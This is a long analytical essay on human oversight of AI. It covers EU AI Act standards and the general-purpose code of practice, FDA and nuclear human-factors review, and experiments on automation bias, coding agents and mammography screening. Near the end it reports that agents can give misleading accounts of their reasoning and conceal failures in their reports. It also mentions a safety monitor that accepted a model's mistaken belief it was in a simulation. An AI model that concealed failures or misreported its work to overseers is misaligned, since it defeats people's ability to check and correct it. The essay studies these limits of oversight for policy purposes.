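The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, which they missed. It renewed the request in mid-2025, but sources disagree about the new deadline. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives August 2025, while a presentation from the Council of the EU gives August 2026. The later date seems more likely because the high-risk rules were then due to apply that month. CEN and CENELEC met that deadline for only one standard.

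In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the development of standards. A European standard normally goes through a public enquiry, in which national members vote and anyone in a member country can comment, and then a formal vote. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that they would skip the formal vote if the enquiry went well and deal with the comments in the next version of the standard. This is a poor trade-off for human factors. If someone spotted a flaw in the test for automation bias during the enquiry, companies might still use the test for years before it was corrected.

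The first draft to reach enquiry was prEN 18286, on quality management, meaning the procedures a company uses to keep its AI systems within the law. It failed because too few national members voted in favour and those that did represented too small a share of the population, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce. The enquiry drew 1,288 comments, and the committee spent a week in London in March 2026 on the disputed ones. The revised text went to a formal vote after all, which CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) shows closing on 11 June. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication in July. It has had legal effect since 14 October 2026, as Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act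 regulatory purposes* records, and is the first harmonised standard under the Act.

The October 2025 draft of this standard had clauses on staff competence, roles and authority, and reporting serious incidents. An annex covered consulting people whose fundamental rights a system might affect, but it was labelled "informative", meaning that it was guidance rather than a requirement. An ethicist could reasonably object that this consultation belongs in the main text, alongside the clauses on staff.

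At a meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, Commission officials blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise, according to ETUC's December 2025 newsletter. About 200 people from 22 European countries had registered for the meeting, so people were evidently not in short supply, but few experts know both machine learning and how to draft standards, and many of those who do have well-paid jobs elsewhere. The same newsletter also suggests other causes, which would take time to resolve however many specialists were involved. The committee was working through more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of the risk management draft, and the Commission had just returned the cybersecurity draft for extensive rewriting.

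The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites late standards as one reason compliance had become harder than expected. It postponed the duties for most high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. Articles 14 and 26 are therefore enacted but not yet binding.

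The Omnibus also softened a general duty on training. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy", but now they only have to take measures to support its development. The requirement to train the people who oversee high-risk systems is separate, but a company that does little general training will have fewer employees to choose from when it needs an overseer.

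### General-purpose models and their code

The EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Its strictest duties apply to providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. These providers must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft, but they do not have to show that a person can supervise it.

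The omission arises because the Act ties oversight to a system's intended purpose, and a general-purpose model has no single purpose to test against. When another company turns the model into a hiring tool, that company becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must comply with Article 14, even though it had no say in how the model was trained. Carlucci and colleagues analyse coding agents used inside an AI developer, which are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. These internal uses may matter most for AGI, because a developer will use its most capable systems before anyone else does.

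A code of practice fills in the details. The Commission appointed independent experts to chair four working groups, which started in September 2024 and produced a first draft by 14 November, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reported. The groups covered transparency and copyright, systemic risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance. Their thirteen chairs and vice-chairs included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the law professor Alexander Peukert and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. About a thousand companies, academics, campaign groups and others took part. The final version appeared in July 2025. The work was multidisciplinary at first, with engineers and governance specialists in separate groups, but the three groups on risk had to agree on a single chapter about safety and security.

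That chapter expects a company's evaluation teams to combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk they are testing for. For biological weapons, this plainly means biologists. For loss of control, another risk in the code, a company could claim that its own machine learning researchers are the relevant experts and leave out HFE specialists, who would also be useful.

Commitment 8 of the code, which covers who inside the company is responsible for risk, is closer to organisational ergonomics. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how to interpret it. Companies must assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. They must give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture.

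In the explanation, lawyers and safety specialists work on the same sentence. It interprets each term by its ordinary meaning, then by the surrounding text and related laws, and then by the rule's purpose. It then compares the result with good practice in other safety-critical industries and turns the answer into a checklist. A company that worked through the checklist honestly should notice the kind of gap that Carlucci and colleagues found, where no published policy named who could pause a system. The four responsibilities still have no job descriptions, so a lawyer, an engineer or an accountant could hold any of them.

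Signing the code is voluntary, and following it does not bring a presumption of conformity. Only a harmonised standard could do that, and by October 2026 the Commission had not asked anyone to write one for general-purpose models. The Commission has begun to use its powers. In November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. It could ask who was on duty and what their screens showed, but only if its staff think to ask. The Omnibus calls for the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm, to have enough permanent staff with "in-depth competences and technical expertise", but does not specify which competences.

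### Human factors evidence before approval

US medical device rules give human factors evidence more force. Makers of many devices need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling them. *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), an FDA guidance document, describes what the agency expects when a mistake in using a device could cause serious harm.

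The manufacturer starts by listing the critical tasks, those that could seriously harm someone if a user did them wrongly or skipped them. It improves the design through early trials. Then it asks representative users to carry out every critical task with the final design, in realistic conditions and after the same training real users would get. Observers record errors and near misses, and ask the participants what went wrong. The company's own employees should not normally take part.

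The guidance recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, such as nurses and patients. It cites a 2003 experiment by Laura Faulkner in which groups of 15 found 97% of the known problems on average. But Faulkner was testing timesheet software, and small groups are much worse at revealing rare errors. If a share p of users would make a particular error, the chance that at least one of n participants makes it is:

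chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A test with 15 participants has about a 79% chance of revealing an error that one user in ten would make, but only a 14% chance if one user in a hundred would make it. If a hundred thousand people then use the device, errors that the test missed could cause many accidents.

The FDA's guidance is not binding, and a manufacturer may propose another method. But manufacturers have a strong reason to follow it because the FDA controls access to the market. If the evidence is weak, the agency can ask for more or refuse permission, and delay costs the company sales. The FDA has also employed specialists to review human factors studies, so a manufacturer cannot count on a vague study being accepted. Since February 2026, the agency's quality rules have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485, which lists usability among the requirements a design must meet. Congress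 tried to create similar leverage in aircraft certification after the 737 MAX crashes.

Nuclear regulators went further and checked who was on the design team. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required applicants to submit a control room design that reflected current human factors principles before they built the panels. Under its *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (2012), reviewers check that the applicant's design team includes human factors engineering, plant operations and other named kinds of expertise. This is about as close as a regulator has come to the joint design process that Read and others want for AGI.

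The AI Act has no close equivalent for most high-risk uses. Outside biometrics, providers generally check their own compliance. As VDE notes, their technical documentation must include an assessment of the oversight measures, but an authority usually sees it only on request. A poor study of operators might therefore go unnoticed until something goes wrong.

The FDA's method would be difficult to apply to AGI because it depends on a known group of users, a list of critical tasks and a design that stays the same after the test, and a general-purpose model has none of these. The method would work much better for the few people who control such a model. Stopping a training run is a critical task, and the users are the staff on call. A developer could put 15 of them through a simulated alert in which the automatic shutdown fails, and record how long each takes to notice.

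### An accord and a call for a ban

US policy on the most capable models relies more on promises. On 29 September 2026, several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

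Oddly, the companies must have auditors a month before the standards those auditors might apply are due. The reported terms also do not specify a profession. A safety team consisting only of machine learning engineers would seem to qualify, as would an auditor who reads documents and never visits a control room. The January standards could still correct this, for instance by requiring timed shutdown drills. But the commitments are voluntary, and a company that fell short would risk embarrassment more than a penalty.

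The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) has over 3,000 members and describes itself as the world's largest association in the field. In March 2026, after the US government had cut off Anthropic's contracts in a dispute over military uses of the company's models, HFES urged Congress in *The AI Danger In the Making* (2026) to prohibit AI in critical applications unless it meets certain conditions. These applications include defence, aviation, healthcare, power systems and transport.

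Some of the conditions are safeguards. The system must show its overseers its current state, goals, performance and next actions. It must stay within safety constraints, answer to human decision makers, and resist attack and manipulation. The other conditions concern testing. Developers must show that the system performs accurately where people will use it, can detect and correct its own unexpected behaviour, and helps the people monitoring it to notice its errors and respond.

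The last of these, the testing condition, is the most valuable because it treats the operator's performance as part of the product. HFES cites decades of research showing that people who oversee automation understand the system poorly, make biased decisions and lose skills, yet it makes human oversight one of its main safeguards. Without the testing condition, these two positions would nearly contradict each other.

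A harder objection to answer is that the statement does not define AI. The FDA had authorised more than a thousand AI-enabled medical devices by 2025. Many of them do one narrow job, such as marking a suspicious area on a scan, and have no goals or intentions to display. A ban that covered them until they passed new tests could harm patients who benefit from them now. HFES would presumably reply that devices with good evidence should pass, but collecting the evidence again takes time.

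More capable systems may be unable to meet the transparency condition at present. Developers can make a model describe its intentions, but they cannot guarantee that the description is accurate. Anthropic's monitor accepted a model's mistaken belief that it was in a simulation. If Congress applied the condition literally, it would in effect ban such systems from hospitals and power stations. Some members of HFES might welcome that. If Congress accepted any plausible display, overseers could trust a system too much.

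HFES called AI "still not sufficiently intelligent" for complex work where lives are at stake. That judgement depends on the model and the task, so it needs revisiting with every release. HFES's warnings about the people who monitor AI systems have held up better, and more reliable systems could even make complacency worse.

The statement does not name anyone to decide whether a system has met the conditions. The FDA could do so for medical devices and the FAA for aircraft, but no US agency licenses general-purpose models, and in defence the Pentagon would be judging systems it had chosen to buy.

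## Experiments on whether people can supervise AI

A rule that puts a person in charge of an AI system assumes that the person can tell when the system is wrong. Researchers can test this assumption by planting errors and counting how many go unnoticed. People usually miss a large share, but that share varies so much between tasks that no single figure describes how well people supervise AI.

### What researchers knew by 2024

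The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in 1983, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recount in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). The more of a job a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are to take over when it fails. The US National Academies reviewed research on human-AI teaming in 2021 and listed similar problems. People who supervise automation tend to lose track of what it is doing, accept its advice too readily, and forget how to do the job themselves.

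In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The difference was 0.23 on Hedges' g, which measures a difference relative to the spread of the scores (0.2 is small and 0.8 is large). Combining the two helped where people were better than the AI and hurt where the AI was better. The combinations still beat unaided people on average, so Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) overstate the result in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* when they describe the combination as doing worse than either alone.

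*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes one of the clearest demonstrations of automation bias, an experiment in breast screening. Researchers gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Real systems make far fewer errors, and no patient's care depended on the ratings, so the experiment shows that experts are susceptible to automation bias but doesn't measure how often it misleads them in a clinic.

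A system can also mislead people by failing to give an alert. Sánchez reports a study in which ten British screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. Overseers may therefore need protection from missing alerts as well as false ones, and designers who test only the alerts a system gives will overlook the errors caused by missing ones.

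### Biased recommendations

The EU AI Act requires human oversight partly to prevent discrimination, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether oversight does this. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report the experiment, which they ran in the summer of 2023 with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. One group worked without AI, another had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" model that favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned the third group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

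Participants followed the fair and the generic model equally, and neither very closely. Even when a model graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But this slight influence changed whom they favoured. Participants without AI favoured women, while those with the generic model favoured men. The fair model removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

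Gaudeul and colleagues see more algorithm aversion (reluctance to take a machine's advice) than automation bias in these results. Participants' pay depended on how well their chosen applicants performed, and most would have earned more by following either model every time. In later interviews, 13 of them put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the model. Whoever wrote that guidance would have to decide what a company should give up for fairness, which improving the interface cannot settle. EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the experiment for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

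An American experiment found a larger effect. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people online to shortlist three of five job candidates in four minutes. Four candidates were equally qualified, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was clearly unsuitable. Without AI, or with neutral advice, participants showed no significant racial preference. When the simulated AI recommended only candidates of one race for a high-status job, participants favoured that race about 90% of the time. Even people who called the recommendations poor changed their choices.

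Differences in study design probably explain much of the gap between 55% and 90%. The European participants were professionals who had stated their own preferences first and saw how the model graded each characteristic, whereas the Americans had little time and no strong reason to reject a recommendation. The percentages also measure different things, since one is based on choices between individual applicants and the other on shortlists with a racial majority.

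Wilson's qualified candidates were equally good, so each shortlist was defensible by itself, and a reviewer could have spotted the discrimination only by comparing many shortlists. Some medical errors are also hard to detect from individual cases. Sánchez cites a sepsis warning model that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers later found that it missed two thirds of cases, which a doctor who sees alerts one patient at a time would struggle to notice. The right control for such failures is therefore to have a statistician analyze the records, rather than requiring a person to approve every decision.

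The AI Act asks that overseers be made aware of their biases, but the evidence that this helps is weak. Some of Wilson's participants first took an implicit association test, a sorting task that measures unconscious associations, in this case between race and status. They appeared to choose candidates who defied the stereotype about 13% more often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. In a trial that Sánchez describes, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy still reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them wrong advice. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may have reduced this effect without eliminating it.

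### Checking the work of agents

An AI agent carries out many steps before a person sees the result. Coding agents suit this kind of experiment because researchers can establish whether the code works. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each. An agent wrote the code, and automatic checks passed or failed it. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it had a fault that the checks caught, and in two it had a fault that they missed. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

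Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result, or 39%. They rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained.

In one task, the code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example again might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. The researchers traced how far participants got with each defect.

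| Stage | Silent defects, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| The participant did more than run the automatic checks | 65 |
| The extra checking concerned a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| It produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| The participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| The participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two by different routes. The largest drop is between the first two rows, so most people checked, but many checked the wrong thing. Telling them to be careful would not help much with that, but helping them choose a test might, and so might more skill. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, although the groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

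After three tasks, the researchers showed participants their results, and the share of defects fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may explain part of the increase. A recent visible failure may also make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence.

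Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed an interface to help people check the work of an AI agent that answers questions by using a web browser and keeps a long record of its steps. The interface lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. After two earlier studies, the researchers asked 12 employees of a large technology company to judge eight finished answers, half of them wrong. Participants had the new interface for four of the answers.

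Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new interface, compared with 35 of 48 with the old one (g = 0.18). The averages in the paper imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, and that the small gain came only from rejecting two fewer correct answers. When they missed an error, they were more confident with the new interface, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 (g = 0.85). These estimates are very uncertain because there were only 12 participants. Still, a company could present such an interface as proof of good oversight when its main effect was to make overseers more confident.

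Participants often approved a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable, but a sensible plan is weak evidence that the agent read the right page. In the preceding study, 12 other people correctly judged 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of requirements. This result fits the explanation, although the tasks were not evenly matched.

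These experiments all took place in single sessions, whereas real overseers do the job for months. Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents weakens the skills it requires, partly through "approval fatigue", in which people stop reading the requests they approve. Careless approvals might also be used to train later models. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add deliberate pauses and displays that help people catch up with what an agent has done, and employers to rotate staff and preserve their skills.

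The best direct evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found adenomas (bowel growths that can become cancerous) 28.4% of the time before their centres introduced AI and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study covered only the three months before and after the introduction of AI, and a change in the mix of patients could account for some of the fall.

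### Errors fixed and errors added

Overseers also overrule outputs that were right, and most of these experiments say little about how often. An invented example shows why it matters. Suppose an AI system handles 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. The overseer corrects 40% of the errors but wrongly overrules 2% of the 950 correct outputs:

gains = 50 × 0.40 = 20

losses = 950 × 0.02 = 19

After reviewing 1,000 cases, the overseer has raised accuracy from 95.0% to 95.1%. An auditor who saw only the 20 corrected errors would probably be impressed. The table changes one part of the example at a time, again with invented figures.

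| Change | Gains | Losses | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| Better test cases help the overseer fix 60% of errors | 30 | 19 | 11 |
| The overseer must record evidence before overruling, which halves wrongful overrides | 20 | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| The same rule also puts the overseer off some good corrections, so that only 30% of errors are fixed | 15 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| The system passes on only 200 doubtful cases, which include 40 of the errors | 16 | 3.2 | 12.8 |
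| The AI improves and makes only 25 errors | 10 | 19.5 | −9.5 |

Wrongful overrides matter so much because correct outputs outnumber errors by 19 to one. Raising the rate of wrongful overrides by one percentage point does as much damage as lowering the share of errors fixed by 19 points. Sending the overseer only the doubtful cases gives the best result in the table, even though the overseer never sees ten of the errors. This approach requires a reliable way to identify doubtful cases.

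In the final row, the same overseer becomes a liability because the AI is better. But this arithmetic gives every mistake equal weight. If a missed error can kill someone and a wrongful override only leads to a second look, an overseer with a negative total may still be worth having.

### The Swedish mammography trial

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared this with a workflow that used AI, in a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one or the other between April 2021 and December 2022.

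Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the extra detection did not bring more false alarms. With AI, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women came to light between screening rounds or within two years of the last one, compared with 1.76 without it. That difference could be due to chance, but screening with AI met the trial's standard for being no worse than screening without it. According to Sánchez, the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

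The workflow used AI to decide how many radiologists would read each examination. The software scored each one from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations went to a single reader. The AI also supported the radiologists in detecting cancers. The workflow resembles the doubtful-cases row in the invented example, except that a person still read every mammogram.

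The task also made checking easy. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when it points to a specific finding that a clinician can quickly inspect, and less when it offers a conclusion that takes as much reasoning to check as to reach. A radiologist can recheck a marked spot in seconds, while someone checking an agent's market research may have to redo much of it. Sánchez treats this as a hypothesis because these trials were not designed to test it.

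The trial shows that radiologists working with AI in this way did better than radiologists without it. Because it compared whole workflows, it cannot show whether the scoring, the extra readers or the detection support made the difference. It also did not test whether radiologists catch the AI's mistakes, because no group relied on AI alone. The result may be enough for a hospital, but it is indirect evidence for a regulator who wants to know whether people can restrain a faulty system.

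Other arrangements gave different results. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compares the Swedish trial, in which radiologists detected 29% more cancers per woman screened, with two others. Replacing one of two radiologists with AI raised the detection rate by only about 4%, while adding AI support to a single reader in South Korea raised it by 13.8%. The review calculates an average but warns against using it because the trials addressed different questions.

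Another design guards against automation bias more directly. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result, so they had to commit to their own judgments before they could defer to it. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had marked it. This design does not save any of the initial reading.

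### Checklists or trials with users

The mammography trial took years and more than 100,000 women, and few companies could run a similar trial for a hiring tool. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a cheaper extreme, in which an auditor uses a checklist to establish whether the overseer has received training, whether the overseer knows about the tendency to trust AI too much, and whether there is a stop button. An auditor can answer such questions quickly, and a small business can afford to prepare for them.

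In the coding experiment, most of the silent defects remained in the code even though participants had practised with the software, knew the limits of the automatic checks, could reject or rewrite any of the code, and nearly always did some extra checking. A checklist that looked only for these conditions could miss the problem.

At the other extreme, a company would watch real overseers review a mix of good and faulty outputs for a set period, and record which faulty ones they caught and which good ones they wrongly overruled. Langer and colleagues point out that this takes people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction, and that a result from one setting may not hold in another. Nobody has settled how often to repeat the test after a change of software or staff. When the test concerns fairness, even defining an error is hard, because definitions of fairness conflict.

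The choice of errors affects the results of these experiments as much as the choice of people does. In the coding experiment, participants fixed 8% of the silent defects in one task and 75% in another, a difference the researchers had not noticed when they tried out the tasks. A company that selected its own test cases could pass or fail solely because of which cases it chose. Someone independent should therefore choose them, ideally from failures that have already happened.

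Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for instance by running a trial when a checklist gives an unclear result. But a checklist can give a clear result even for a poor arrangement, as it would have in the coding example. It would be better to base the decision to run a trial on how serious a mistake could be. Wu, Ziems and colleagues (2026), in *When Does AI Augment Work?*, name properties of a task that could help a regulator decide: whether a qualified person can recognise a bad output, whether anyone can undo it before it does serious harm, and how much is at stake. They also want companies to count the time people spend checking, which productivity figures often leave out.

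An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine goes further and argues that the AI Act should make tests of human oversight compulsory. In an earlier experiment by the article's writers, people did not learn to disregard bad recommendations, even after an explanation and several rounds of practice. A compulsory trial for every high-risk system would be expensive. As a cheaper alternative, an employer could insert known errors into ordinary work and see who notices, as long as it removed them before they affected anyone. This would also measure how overseers perform when they are not expecting a test.

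### No comparison of mixed teams

These experiments varied the advice, the display, the workflow or the individual overseer. None compared a multidisciplinary team with a single-discipline team at finding an AI system's risks or designing safeguards against them. The Joint Research Centre brought together 14 researchers from several disciplines to discuss its results, and later eight policymakers. Both meetings produced ideas for better oversight, but neither had a single-discipline group for comparison. Langer and colleagues argue, plausibly but without measuring the effect, that psychologists should help to design oversight tests.

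Such an experiment would not be especially difficult. Researchers could plant known hazards in a design, give that design to every team, keep team size and hours constant, and vary only the members' professions. They would need to count false alarms as well as hazards found, for the same reason that overseers' wrongful overrides matter. Choosing hazards without favouring one profession would be harder, since a list written by HFE specialists would probably suit them.

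### When the system is better than its overseer

An AGI might outperform its overseers at most of what it does, and a trial that Sánchez reviews offers some evidence about that situation. In the trial, 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases, some with access to the language model GPT-4 and some without. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, yet the doctors who could use it gained almost nothing. The trial did not measure why, and its six written cases differ greatly from work on a hospital ward.

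Better systems also give people less reason to pay attention. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua's older study of recruitment, found that people and AI may perform best together when the AI is lower quality, depending on the people involved. Supervision may therefore need to change as systems become more reliable, though this finding alone does not justify weakening an AGI.

People can sometimes check a system that is more capable than they are. A mathematician who could not have found a proof can still have a computer verify each step, if the proof is written in a formal language. A radiologist can inspect a marked spot without knowing how the software found it. Wu and colleagues' questions about checking and undoing an output therefore apply to more capable systems better than any percentage from these experiments does. However, much of what people would want from an AGI, such as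 a long-term economic plan, has no equivalent of a proof checker and is hard to reverse.

Experiments get harder to run as systems improve, because researchers must know which outputs are wrong to count the errors that overseers miss. When a system outperforms every available expert, researchers can know this only for problems with known answers or defects that people have planted, and the system's own mistakes may look quite different. The coding experiment also didn't include defects that anything was trying to hide. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that agents can give misleading accounts of their reasoning or conceal failures in their reports, which would presumably make an overseer's task harder.

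Even for present systems, the experiments differ from oversight in practice. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most controlled studies use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures, and that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI at work. In the agent experiments, people mostly reviewed finished work at their own pace. None of these experiments required anyone to take over within seconds, as Uber's operator in Tempe had to, or to shut down a system after an alarm. An overseer may be able to shut down a system without matching its abilities, if the alarm is reliable and the shutdown mechanism works.

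## How mixed teams work together, and what gets in the way

The oversight experiments did not compare mixed teams with single-discipline ones, so most of the evidence on joint work comes from people who tried it and recorded what happened. These field studies can show how lawyers and engineers divide a task and where they get stuck. They rarely show that working together made the product safer, because there is no version built without the lawyers to compare it with.

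*Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how mixed teams work together. The study followed a small AI company as it turned the EU AI Act into tasks for its programmers.

### Fourteen requirements in ninety minutes

The company makes software that supports training and daily work in industry, and has about ten people in development and related roles. None of its products counts as high-risk under the Act, but its leaders wanted to be ready in case the rules applied later. The company was already certified to ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. That certification covers an organisation's procedures, whereas the Act sets duties for each system, so developers could not use the certification to work out what a particular product must record or disclose.

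Jarvers, the study's first author, was also the company's AI governance officer. Jarvers used earlier work with legal scholars to reduce the relevant articles to 14 requirements under six headings, including data governance, risk management and human oversight. Jarvers and the chief technology officer then met twice to adapt the requirements to the company's work.

In November 2025, eight employees met for 90 minutes, the most paid time the leadership would allow. They were three AI engineers, four full-stack developers (programmers who work on both the visible and the hidden parts of an application) and a product owner. They split into three groups, balanced by knowledge and seniority, and each group took two of the six headings. For every requirement, the group wrote down what the product already did, what it still needed and what the team could do about it. Everyone then placed the plans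 on a chart of impact against effort. An outside researcher helped run the session and kept separate notes.

Afterwards the two authors turned the plans into specific actions and agreed a 12-month schedule with the technology chief. The actions went into the task-tracking software the team used for its ordinary work.

The human oversight requirement, which comes from Article 14, passed through five steps.

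| Step | What happened to the oversight requirement |
|---|---|
| Preparation | Jarvers condensed Article 14 into a requirement called "human oversight design", and the technology chief checked that it was relevant |
| Presentation | Jarvers explained it to the eight participants along with the other 13 |
| Assessment | One group noted that users review the AI's output, that the product has access controls and that the AI takes no action on its own |
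| Prioritisation | The team placed it in or near the corner of the chart for high impact and low effort |
| Post-processing | The first action was to document the existing design with screenshots and workflow diagrams. Designing warnings about automation bias was further down the list |

The steps turned a legal phrase into a task a developer could take on. But the workshop record contains no mention of a check on whether users who review the output catch its mistakes. The team treated its review step as oversight, although most hidden defects remained after a review in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. An HFE specialist would probably have asked for a trial with planted errors. That takes much more work than taking screenshots, so the requirement would no longer have counted as low-effort.

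### Why developers welcomed some rules and resented others

Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos followed up three other requirements for eight weeks, and chose them to illustrate three different reactions.

They call the first reaction convergence, meaning that the law requires something the team already wants. The Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs, and the developers wanted better records to help them find faults. Two developers spent about 32 hours in total installing Langfuse, an open-source tool that records each step of an AI system's work. When customers report an error, the engineers can now trace what happened instead of relying on an incomplete description.

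In other cases, existing practice was enough. The Act requires that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. An audit of about two hours found that the company's chatbot made this clear through its name, icon and opening message, so the only work left was to document this. The team also counted human oversight among these cases.

The third reaction was disconnection. Jarvers interviewed three developers and drew diagrams of the software's architecture with them, which took about eight hours and met part of the Act's requirement for technical documentation. The developers rated the diagrams' value beyond compliance as negligible. Unclear law produced the same reaction. The European Commission was supposed to issue a simplified documentation template for small firms, but had not done so 20 months after the Act was enacted. The team also builds on other companies' models, and struggled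 to work out what the rules on training data required of it.

The authors explain the pattern by who benefits from each requirement. Participants rated requirements that help users or developers as high-impact, and those that mainly help auditors as low-impact. This explanation is plausible, but it is also a reason not to let developers set the priorities alone, because someone has to argue for documents whose readers aren't involved in the decision. Boeing's engineers, for example, left the MCAS safety assessment out of date, although people outside the design team needed it.

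The workshop seems to have improved how participants felt about governance. One now saw it as "less like a necessary evil", and four wanted developers and the governance officer to make and carry out decisions together. Yet seven of the eight still agreed that the requirements compete with product quality for time and resources. The survey asked for names, and the results went to a colleague whose job was governance, so participants were probably somewhat polite in their answers. They also answered the same eight questions about their attitudes before and after the workshop, but the paper does not report how the scores changed.

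The firm already had two certificates and was preparing for rules it didn't yet face, so it was an unusually willing subject. Nobody compared it with a similar firm whose governance officer simply handed out the tasks. The team was also less mixed than the method suggests, since the legal knowledge came from one employee and earlier advisers, and nearly everyone else wrote software.

### Other ways of joining disciplines

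Researchers have tried at least five other arrangements. They differ mainly in how long the specialists stay and whether they have to produce anything together.

| Arrangement | Who took part | What they produced | Evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint analysis of one clinical system | Two people from the developer, two AI Act specialists and a professor | A map of duties and needs, from regulator to patient | None measured |
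| Toolkit for complying with the AI Act | British academics and an Italian AI company, with up to 23 advisers | A free web application | Three sessions on usability, but no test in real projects |
| One-off workshop on interactive AI | 13 people from universities, regulators, civil society and business | Recommendations for research and policy | None measured |
| Embedded ethics | Ethicists or social scientists who join a development team | Analysis of ethical problems as they come up | Its advocates say that teams become more alert to new concerns |
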